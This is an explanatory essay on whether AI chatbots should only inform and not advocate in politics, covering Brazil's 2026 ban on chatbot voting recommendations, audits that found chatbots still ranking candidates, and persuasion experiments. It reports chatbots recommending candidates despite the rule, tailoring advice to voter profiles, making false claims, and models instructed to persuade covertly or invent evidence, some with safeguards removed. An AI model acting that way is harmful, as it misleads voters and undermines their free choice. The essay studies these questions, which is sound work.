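# Limiting AI to information instead of advocacy in political deliberation

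## What it means to limit an AI to informing

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about candidates, laws and ballot measures, and their answers can change political opinions. For that reason, some researchers, companies and governments want AI systems to inform people about politics but never argue for a side. Specifying which answers this rule forbids is harder than it sounds.

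Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether to support an upcoming rent control measure in her city, which would cap yearly rent increases in older buildings. The chatbot could recommend that she vote yes because she rents and the cap would protect her. It could instead list facts, giving the size of the cap and the buildings it covers, and adding that tenants in rent-controlled flats tend to stay longer and that some landlords respond to rent control by selling or converting flats they used to let. It could summarise only what supporters and opponents of the measure believe. Or it could write two short speeches, one for the measure and one against, each as persuasive as it can make it.

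The recommendation is advocacy, which here means arguing for one political conclusion, candidate or policy. The list and the summary are information provision, which means giving facts, explanations or reports of other people's views without recommending anything. Everyone who wants a limit would rule out the lone recommendation, but they disagree about what should replace it.

The strictest proposal would limit an AI to giving voters facts. Brazil went part of the way in 2026, when it banned chatbots from making voting recommendations. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025), a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, traces the facts-only ideal to early twentieth-century journalists, who borrowed objectivity from the sciences and also found it good business because they wanted readers on all sides. But somebody has to choose the facts. If a list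 of facts about a rent cap leaves out landlords who convert flats, every remaining sentence is still true, but the list favors the cap. This is selection, the choice of which true statements to include, omit or put first. Framing can have a similar effect through wording or context. For example, the same cap can be called "protection from rent increases" or "price controls on housing". Stray notes that even the most biased media rarely lie outright, because there are so many other ways to shape a story from facts.

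The selection of information can be uneven without anyone planning it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, the chatbot listed a string of positions for Senator Shelley Moore Capito but gave no comparable list for Rachel Fetty Anderson, who had published less on the subject. It was honest not to fill the gap with generic Democratic positions, but Johnson still had far more to like or dislike about Capito.

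Balanced presentation means setting out the main positions on a disputed question without endorsing any, as in the summary of supporters and opponents. Stray favours a version in which people on each side judge whether the answer represents them fairly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pointed NPR to an election page where it promises to keep the chatbot's answers politically neutral, though a list of facts could equally be called neutral. The characteristic failure of balanced presentation is false balance, which means treating positions equally when the evidence for them is unequal. If nearly all the evidence shows that rent-controlled tenants move less often, an answer that gives equal space to people who deny this misleads the voter about the evidence.

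The two speeches come from paired advocates, human or AI, who are assigned opposite sides and argue before the same audience, as in a courtroom. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a version in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than either, though they had the supervision of AI in mind more than elections. Long before that, John Stuart Mill argued that people should hear an opinion from someone who believes it and defends it in earnest, and that a teacher's summary was a poor substitute. An AI assigned to a side can defend it, though not as someone who believes it. But two strong arguments may not cancel out for a listener who is weaker than both arguers, since she may side with whichever one writes better.

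### Why limit it at all

The worry about AI advocacy comes from an idea about how citizens in a democracy should change their minds. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote of "the unforced force of the better argument", and John Rawls held that citizens owe one another reasons that any of them could reasonably accept. On either account, a voter should be able to examine what persuaded her and still agree with it.

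Canvassers and columnists often go beyond informing, and hardly anyone proposes to confine them to facts. AI differs mostly in scale. Canvassers lean in different directions, and a person who hears one often hears another. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT. A slight bias in which facts it puts first would push everyone who asks it about rent control in the same direction, and none of them could detect this from their own conversations. They couldn't look it up either, because companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, as Rafael Batista, a postdoctoral fellow at Johns Hopkins who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR.

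Batista also warned that a chatbot may pick out whatever supports the user's existing leaning, so that she leaves "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." This would push renters and landlords further apart rather than steer millions of people the same way. A ban on advocacy does little to prevent it, since a chatbot can reinforce a user's leaning with well-chosen true facts.

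### How many people ask chatbots about politics

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 U.S. adults in mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Eight percent, or something like 20 million people, were using chatbots for information about those elections. According to a local news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. These shares are based on only 427 respondents, so each could be off by nearly six points.

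Other polls give very different numbers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, puts the share at 8% to 40% of adults, depending on how the question is asked. In Verasight's March poll, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of 1,000 adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves 44% who do.

The wording probably explains much of the gap. Verasight asked people why they use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, with "I never" do so as one of the choices. The question was worded as if everyone does this, and it covered all of politics over any period, whereas Pew asked about one election. A month earlier, Gottfried and colleagues had found that only 49% of adults use chatbots for anything. If 44% use them for politics, nearly every chatbot user does, which is hard to reconcile with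 the 13% of adults in the same Pew survey who get news from them.

The share of adults who count as using AI for news also depends on the pollster's threshold. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll from May in which 7% of adults relied on AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for news and 57% did not use it for news at all. The remaining third or so could be counted either way.

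Some people get political answers from AI without opening a chatbot. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, but 62% said they were likely to use Google Search, which places AI summaries above some of its results. Gottfried and colleagues report that six in ten adults read such summaries. Someone who reads an AI summary about rent control may well tell a pollster that she has never asked an AI about politics.

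Records of actual conversations do not depend on what people remember or admit, but they are not a representative sample of the population. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million public chatbot conversations, under a definition broad enough to include drafting a complaint to a government agency. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Jonathan Nagler of New York University put the political share at 5% to 18% of queries in his datasets. Factual questions, such as the date of the election, far outnumbered requests for a judgment. This is compatible with Pew's finding that 40% of people who used AI for the election wanted help choosing, because one person can ask ten factual questions and then ask whom to vote for.

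### Aim, content and effect

People who want AI to inform and not persuade can mean different things by persuasion, depending on whether they define it by the speaker's intent, the answer's content, or the effect on the listener's opinion.

The test of aim counts an answer as persuasion if the speaker means to change the listener's mind. Suppose two chatbots produce the same list of facts about rent control, one run by the city's election office and the other by a landlords' association campaigning against the measure. The association's list is persuasion and the office's list is information. Campaigns already use chatbots, and Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that they may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. A campaign's aim is obvious, but with a general-purpose chatbot it is unclear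 whose aim should count. The company may have given no instruction about rent control, and the model may still lean one way because of its training.

The test of content is whether an answer states a conclusion, regardless of motive, so "Vote yes" fails and the list passes. Its great advantage is that anyone who has the text can apply it, and a ban on recommendations relies on it. But it misses a lot, because the list still passes when the line about landlords is left out. It also catches some answers that look harmless. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter named Taylor who wanted to help stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in a mayoral primary and asked Claude for strategic options. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. That is a recommendation, but Taylor chose the goal and Claude supplied only the means. The test is also hard to apply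 to the two opposed speeches on rent control, because each speech states a conclusion but the two together do not.

Under the test of effect, an answer is persuasion if it changes people's opinions. A researcher asks people about rent control, shows some of them the answer, then asks everyone again and compares the two groups. The honest and complete list may well count as persuasion under this test. A renter who had never thought about landlords converting flats may switch from yes to no after reading it, and in experiments factual claims have accounted for much of the persuasion. A clumsy "vote yes" that changes nobody's mind would not count. Comparing averages can also miss persuasion. If the two speeches move half the audience toward yes and half toward no, the average can stay the same even though nearly everyone's opinion has changed.

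So the same list can count as information if judged by its content and as persuasion if judged by its effect, while its aim depends on who runs the chatbot. The worry about one system reaching millions of listeners concerns effect, but a rule has to rest on something a company or court can check, which will usually be content. A chatbot could therefore follow the rule fully and still shift the vote.

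### The case against a limit

Stray considers regulating the effect on voters directly. A developer could measure voting intentions before and after conversations and adjust the model until the average shift was close to zero. But this training would not distinguish between changing one's mind for good reasons and for bad ones. The model could reach zero by hiding crucial information, arguing against the user or even lying to her. Stray compares this to a problem that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, in which a robot penalised for any change in its surroundings also resists changes that people make.

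This rests on a simpler objection, that some opinions ought to change. If the voter supports rent control because she wrongly thinks it covers her building, a chatbot that leaves her view alone has failed her. The objection counts against non-persuasion as a goal, but much less against balanced presentation. Stray himself wants people to change their minds after seeing the best arguments and counter-arguments.

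People may also want arguments or advice, as Taylor and many of Pew's election users did. In Verasight's poll, 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for, but more than a third were comfortable with it. A blanket rule limiting AI to information would deny them that help with their own votes, though a vote affects other people more than a diet does.

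Some would give up on neutral chatbots altogether. Different AI systems could take different sides, as newspapers do, and Stray names Grok, the chatbot on X, as an explicit attempt at this. It is not obvious why a left-wing newspaper may argue for rent control but a left-wing chatbot may not. Stray objects that people would end up with chatbots that agree with them, but the same is true of newspapers, and most democracies tolerate it. His other objection, which is more specific to AI, is that no designer can work out the right stance on every issue in every country beforehand. A newspaper can ignore a rent control measure in a town it has never covered, but people will still ask a chatbot about it, and the chatbot needs some default answer.

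## Brazil's 2026 ban on voting recommendations by chatbots

Brazil requires chatbots to decline when a voter asks whom to vote for. On 2 March 2026, seven months before a general election, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) unanimously amended its rules on campaign advertising. The court runs the country's elections and judges disputes about them. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) forbids companies that offer AI systems to "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates, campaigns or parties, "even if the user requests it". A second clause forbids them to express opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, "directly or indirectly".

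Justice Nunes Marques, who presented the rule to the court, said briefly that it was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how voters decide. In the same opinion, he defended leafleting and other campaigning in the "real world" as immune to the manipulation common online. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) describes the aim as protecting voters' free choice. Nunes Marques did not explain why a chatbot interferes with a voter's choice by giving advice she asked for, when a friend may freely give her the same advice.

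Most of the rule defines advocacy by what the chatbot says, so a prosecutor needs only the transcript to show a violation. The words "directly or indirectly" cover more and are harder to apply, because an answer that looks neutral on its own can be part of a pattern that favours one candidate.

### What the chatbots answered

A few weeks after the rule took effect, the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the "best candidates for the 2026 elections" were. All three ranked candidates, according to AFP's report, published in The Star as *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" was that the technically best options were Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, and Romeu Zema, a former governor of Minas Gerais. Freitas had already ruled out running. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was seeking a fourth term, ranked between second and fifth.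 His main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, ranked last or did not appear. All three chatbots plainly broke the rule, but asking them one question cannot show how common such breaches were.

*Boca de IA* (2026), a study by the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, tested seven chatbots before and after the rule. Researchers opened a new free account with each chatbot and asked twelve questions, each in a fresh conversation. They asked whom to vote for, who the best candidate for president was, who would be best on crime, health and the economy, who would make the best governor in each of five states, who the candidates were, and whether Brazil's voting machines were reliable. The share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% in March, before the rule, to 78% in May.

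The whole increase comes from Meta AI, so it doesn't show that the companies in general ignored the rule. Meta AI refused election questions in March, but in May, after Meta had switched to a new model, it ranked candidates in every answer. The average for the other six chatbots fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. DeepSeek dropped from 73% to 36% and often sent users to the court's website instead. Claude rose from 17% to 55%, but there were so few questions that this is a difference of about four answers.

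ITS Rio also read the rule very strictly. Since there was no settled case law, it treated any ordering of candidates as a forbidden ranking, whatever the criterion. When asked for the best presidential candidate, Claude replied that it could not recommend one, described the leading names in the polls, starting with Lula, and suggested ways to compare their programmes. ITS Rio gives this reply as an example of ranking. Meta AI's score of 100% suggests that even an answer to "who are the candidates?" counted. On this reading, a chatbot could hardly name two candidates without breaking the rule, so 78% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots told people how to vote.

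Some answers went well beyond a list. When researchers asked who would be the best governor of São Paulo, Perplexity replied that the "strongest name" was Freitas, but it based this on his prospects of winning, citing polls and a betting market that gave him an 82.5% chance.

By August the figure had risen to 90% of answers. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reports that this was the result of the institute's fourth round, which covered the presidency and the governorships of all 27 states. The figure is not strictly comparable with May's because far more of the questions were about governors. Alves (2026), in *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas*, attributes the research to both the institute and federal prosecutors, and calls the rankings violations.

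Between 24 June and 1 July, Ekō, an international group that campaigns for corporate accountability, created three profiles of Brazilian voters with different political leanings and used them to put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI. The questions ranged from basic voting rules to popular conspiracy theories. According to an editorial on the study, Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), the chatbots mostly recommended a vote that matched the profile. Grok recommended Flávio Bolsonaro to the conservative voter, adding that a vote for Lula made no sense given the profile, and recommended Lula to the progressive voter.

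Advice like this may not favour either candidate across a divided electorate, but the Brazilian rule still forbids it because it is a recommendation. It also makes each voter surer of what she already thought, which is what Batista warned about in the American case.

In the same study, Meta AI falsely stated that Jair Bolsonaro had been neither convicted nor jailed over the attempted coup. A chatbot that never recommended a candidate could make the same mistake, and for some voters it would matter more than a recommendation.

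### The court's assessment

On 2 September the court's unit for countering disinformation told the Electoral Prosecution Office that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to recommend candidates. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) contrasts this statement with a new study of eight chatbots, which would pick a candidate if given the right prompt, even though their makers had built them to avoid endorsements. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026), published the same week, describes 1,679 conversations and 18,360 answers from tools including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and also reports that they suggested candidates. The two reports may describe the same research, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

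The court's unit and its critics could both be right about what they saw. Many chatbots first refuse when someone asks for a recommendation, and a reader who stops there will conclude that they behave responsibly. ITS Rio counted what came after the refusal, and Ekō gave the chatbots a profile that invited tailored advice. The companies may also have changed their products between April and September. Still, voters read past the first sentence and often mention what they care about, so a check that uses only a bare request for a recommendation would miss many of the answers they get.

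The September research also raised the problem of distrust in the electoral system, which has little to do with candidates. Mori (2026), in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*, reports that a survey by the research centre InternetLab found AI tools had been reinforcing that distrust. The Brazilian Report notes that chatbots got most election facts right but still cast doubt on the voting machines.

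Two days before the first round on 4 October, a survey by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a university and research institute, gave the court some support: the chatbots avoided telling people how to vote. But *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reports that 98.7% of answers naming both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro named Lula first. Caparroz adds that this is not a sign of political preference. Lula was the sitting president and had led most first-round polls, which could explain the order. Alphabetical order could not, since both "Flávio" and "Bolsonaro" come before "Lula". A chatbot that always lists candidates by their standing in the polls treats them all by the same rule, but it still puts the front-runner first nearly every time. The ban on "prioritising" candidates might or might not cover this. Any list has to put someone first, but a company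 could vary the order from one answer to the next.

### Recommending with a filtered list

Suppose a voter tells a chatbot that she can barely afford food and asks which parties put the cost of living first. The chatbot answers by naming three parties, without recommending any of them. Everything it wrote may be true, but it has given her a shortlist based on what she said she cares about most, and that list leaves out every other party. If it had named only one party, the answer would be close to a voting recommendation.

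Choosing which parties belong on the list also involves a judgement that the user doesn't see. One party may promise to cap food prices and another to cut taxes so that people have more to spend, and both could claim to put the cost of living first. If the chatbot counts only price caps, it has taken an unstated position on economic policy.

When ITS Rio asked which presidential candidate was best for fighting crime, Grok offered a "practical recommendation". It said Ronaldo Caiado had the best proven record of reducing violence in a state, and Flávio Bolsonaro suited voters who wanted a tougher national policy. Grok named no overall winner, but it narrowed a much longer field to two candidates for voters worried about crime.

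A strict court could treat a list of candidates who meet a voter's criteria as a suggestion or as indirect favouring. It would then be hard for a chatbot to tell someone which candidates support a particular bill. Most of the Americans in Pew's survey who used chatbots for election information wanted to know candidates' positions. A lenient court would allow almost any recommendation, provided the chatbot phrased it as such a list.

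A chatbot could avoid the worst of this by setting out every party's position on living costs and letting the voter filter them. With a dozen candidates the answer would be long, and many people would ask for a shorter one. Current chatbots also don't do this yet. ITS Rio found that they rarely mentioned candidates with little support in the polls, such as Samara Martins and Rui Costa Pimenta, so they often filtered the options before the voter had said anything about herself.

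### Enforcement

The ban carries no specific penalty. Diogo Rais, a lawyer who specialises in electoral law, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but nobody has set the amount in advance and a company could challenge it. In response to AFP's test, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google said Gemini's answers depend on users' prompts and do not necessarily reflect the company's views, but the ban applies even when the user asks for a recommendation.

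The TSE's *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) also requires internet companies, including providers of generative AI and chatbots, to submit plans showing how they will comply with the election rules. OpenAI accepts in its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), dated 16 August, that ChatGPT needs stress tests and safeguards against electoral favouring and voting recommendations. It also warns that no safeguard can guarantee error-free answers and that the same prompt can produce different results. This variation can make a breach harder to prove, because a company can run the same question again and get an acceptable answer.

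OpenAI's plan places products that other companies build on its models outside its main scope, and it disclaims responsibility for content that third-party apps display inside ChatGPT. A voter using a small company's election chatbot might therefore be talking to an OpenAI model without the safeguards described for ChatGPT. In *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, Michelotti and Dourado (2026) point to a related gap in the resolution, which does not address small AI companies with no representative in Brazil. They also object that the resolution leaves "chatbot" and "generative AI" undefined, and that an already overburdened court has become the country's main AI regulator because Congress has not passed a general law.

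A better test would probably help more than a better definition of "chatbot". Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argues that Brazil has the ban but lacks public tests of whether chatbots comply with it. Outside groups have run tests, but each chose its own questions and its own definition of a violation. If the court published a set of questions, including some that include a voter profile, and stated whether listing candidates in poll order counts as ranking them, companies would at least know what they had to change.

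### Advice that voters want

Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, argues that a blanket ban deprives voters of useful help. Before the UK's local elections in May 2026, one in seven voters were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so. Party programmes are hard to use without some prior knowledge. Online questionnaires that match people to parties mostly attract voters who are already educated and interested in politics. A chatbot can start from what voters already know and answer follow-up questions at any hour without making them feel stupid, so the least informed voters may lose the most from a ban.

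Whether voters lose much from the ban depends on how good the advice is, and Dutch evidence suggests it is poor. Before the Netherlands' parliamentary election in October 2025, the national data protection authority tested popular chatbots and found that they vastly over-recommended two of the fifteen parties. It warned voters not to use them for voting advice. A follow-up test before the March 2026 municipal elections found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones, apparently because they had less information about them. Voters who know little about politics are also the least likely to notice that a chatbot has matched them with the wrong party.

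Erikson concludes from these failures that voting advice should be regulated but remain available. She would require platforms to disclose when and how a political advertisement was targeted, require AI companies to adopt policies that limit bias and error in voting advice, and have independent auditors check the results. A public agency could oversee the audits, or universities or civil society groups could do so where no suitable agency exists.

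Parts of this would be easier to check than Brazil's ban on indirect favouring. An auditor could write a voter profile from one party's published positions, see whether the chatbot recommends that party, and repeat the test for every other party. That would have caught the Dutch problem. The test would work less well for voters whose views fit no party, or who care more about a candidate's honesty than the programme. It also would not address the Brazilian court's objection, which is that algorithms should not interfere in the vote even when their advice is accurate.

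## Experiments in which factual claims did the persuading

Brazil's rule stops a chatbot from telling a voter whom to choose but lets it give her facts. In large experiments with AI, arguing from facts and evidence changed more minds than telling stories or appealing to people's morals. Some theories of political psychology predict that facts will seldom change anyone's mind about politics, because people defend the views of their own group whatever the evidence. If that were so, the rule would remove most of the danger.

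In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models try to change the political opinions of adults in the UK. The paper reports 76,977 participants across three studies, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 separate individuals. The models argued for 707 positions, such as reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 or letting the police use live facial recognition in public, and the topics also included the regulation of private renting.

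### Measuring a change of opinion

Each participant first rated one policy on three scales from 0 to 100, covering how much they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. They then exchanged messages with an AI for two to ten turns and answered the same questions again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about harmless subjects such as pets and phones. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, so an effect of ten points means that people who talked politics with the AI ended up, on average, ten points closer to its position than the control group.

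The researchers instructed the models to persuade the user without telling her so, and randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. One strategy had the AI tell stories about people affected by the policy, and another had it show that people like the user already agreed. Under "moral reframing", the AI connected the policy to values the user had expressed. "Deep canvassing", which comes from door-to-door campaigning, had it ask questions and listen before it argued. A debating strategy drew on the rhetoric of the UK Parliament, a combined strategy let the AI mix all of these, and a basic version told it only to be as persuasive as it could.

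The AI's instructions for the information strategy were to lead with evidence, look for facts the user probably didn't know, cite specific studies, and build "a logical case rather than using emotional appeals". A facts-only rule might include much the same instructions, but here all the facts had to support one side.

### Facts against other strategies

The information strategy worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, or 27% more. The runner-up beat the basic instruction by only 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the AI no strategy. These two strategies may still work well for human campaigners. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an AI could be at a particular disadvantage in using them, for example if people find it less empathic than a person.

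The researchers attribute the result to information density, the number of checkable factual claims an AI makes in a conversation. "Rents in the city rose 8% last year" would count as a claim, but "everyone deserves a secure home" would not. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 466,769 such claims. To test this method, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts closely matched the model's, with a correlation of 0.87.

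Strategies that produced more claims moved opinion further, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information strategy and fewer than ten with the others.

Information density, measured as the estimated number of claims the AI made, explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the studies. Each condition was one combination of model, training, strategy and personalization. The figure rose to 75% among only the models that their developers had trained for public use. These percentages describe differences in persuasiveness between versions of an AI, not how much of any one person's change of mind was caused by facts.

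The claims may not explain all of this effect. The researchers randomly assigned strategies, but not the number of claims, and the information strategy also told the AI to explain complex points simply and correct misconceptions, either of which could have helped persuade people. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only eight strategies to compare. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99.

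A later experiment came closer to varying density directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made an AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The drop can't be attributed to the facts alone, since the length and speed of the messages also changed, but it is hard to believe that the facts played no part.

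### Training, tailoring and lasting effects

Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text, could raise persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The method that worked was a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of open models, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.3 points from a base of 7.3. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the effect of one open model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a GPT-4o model from August 2024. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

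The reward model scored replies only by how much they were likely to change opinions, but the open models that used it still made about one more factual claim per conversation. A company that trained a chatbot purely to persuade might therefore end up with one that sounds more informative.

Personalization made the models only slightly more persuasive, though many people had feared a much larger effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in the later studies also their age, party and education. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. A rule against using personal data in political answers would therefore do little to weaken an AI that argues for a fixed side. In Brazil, by contrast, Ekō's voter profiles changed which candidate the chatbot recommended.

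A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message written by the same model. But the participants were paid to take part, and someone who uses her phone to ask a quick question about a rent cap may not stay for a nine-minute conversation with two dozen facts in it.

### The cost in accuracy

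An AI that makes more factual claims could at least leave people better informed, provided the claims are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score every claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated well with those of human fact-checkers. 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

Claims were less accurate in the conditions that persuaded most. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers also looked at the combinations of model, training and strategy that they expected to persuade most. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation,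 30% of them inaccurate. The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points, with 16% of claims inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that false claims are not more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one large open model that it could make up evidence whenever this would be more convincing, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also says that inaccuracy tends to rise with persuasive power, but that this does not mean inaccuracy causes it. A model asked for two dozen facts about housing policy may run out of accurate ones and add inaccurate ones.

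The test with made-up evidence was weak, because permission to invent raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But developers may be able to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness. When the researchers trained open models to imitate successful conversations (supervised fine-tuning), accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same.

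Listeners are unlikely to keep an arguer accurate. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that listeners' sense that an arguer had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and they also shifted voters' preferences mainly with facts and evidence. In all three countries, models arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims.

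### Newer models

The information strategy's advantage did not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same information instruction and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade. They ran two experiments, in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models argued about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition.

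Across all the models, the information instruction made no clear difference. In the November experiment, 14.0% of people moved to the AI's side on the minimum wage under the information instruction, compared with 13.7% under the plain instruction. On tuition, the figures were 15.8% and 18.4%. These figures are shares of people who changed sides, so they cannot be compared directly with the points on Hackenburg's scales.

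The results behind this average differed widely between companies. With the information instruction, the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0, and GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in August. Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok did somewhat better with the instruction, and the results for Google's Gemini were mixed. Chen and colleagues say the instruction's effect depends on the model. This is clearly right for GPT, but the gains for Claude and Grok are less certain. In August both gains were below one percentage point, well within the margin of error, and in November they were about three points with wide margins.

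To find out why, Chen and colleagues had an AI rate 4,790 conversations on ten persuasive techniques. Conversations that relied heavily on sources, evidence and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The technique most closely linked to persuasion was a call to action, such as suggesting that the user sign a petition, and GPT-5 often did this under the plain instruction. That may be why it became so much less persuasive when it had to concentrate on evidence. But persuasion could also lead to the calls to action, since a chatbot may suggest a petition only once the user is starting to agree.

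This result weakens the claim that more facts always mean more persuasion, but it doesn't show that facts are harmless. The ratings measured how prominent the evidence was in a conversation, not how many claims the AI made, and models under the plain instruction used facts too. Even with GPT-5, where the information instruction did worst, it moved 11 in every 100 people.

### Allowing only accurate information

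If the best persuaders make more mistakes, an obvious remedy is to require an AI to be truthful. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They used conspiracy theories, which suit the experiment because most are false. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. The researchers checked the theories and found that 91% were false.

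Three of the four studies used GPT-4o. One used a version with almost all of its safeguards removed. Another used the standard public model, with instructions that allowed it to invent evidence. In the third, which had 818 participants, researchers instead told the standard model to persuade people but to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
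|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, free to invent evidence | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the accuracy rule, the AI was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at talking people out of one. The rule cut its power to spread the theory by more than 60%. Its effect when arguing against the theory fell only from 12.9 points to 11.0, a drop that could easily be chance. Of all these experiments, this one gives the best evidence for a rule about facts.

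Part of the accuracy rule's effect came from the AI changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory under the rule, it did not, and it often argued against the theory while setting out the accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the AI argued for the theory and had 64% of the effect it had when it could invent evidence. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the rule's effect to the changes of side, but by their own figures these account for less than half of it, and weaker arguments account for the rest.

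The comparison probably makes the rule look better than it is. The standard model had explicit permission to invent evidence, which an ordinary chatbot does not have, so some of the improvement may come from removing that permission. The researchers also recruited participants separately for each study, and those in the accuracy study were about eleven years younger on average. They did not register a separate plan for that study in advance, and they treat its results as exploratory.

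An instruction also works only if the model follows it. In the election experiments, inaccuracies appeared "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", according to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025). Building the rule into the model may work better. In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. When GPT-5.2 was told to argue for a theory, it usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points.

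The results for those three models are another reason to doubt that the persuasion comes from false claims. When promoting a theory, Claude made false claims 41% of the time and Gemini 89% of the time, yet Claude raised belief more, by 23.2 points compared with 16.1 for Gemini.

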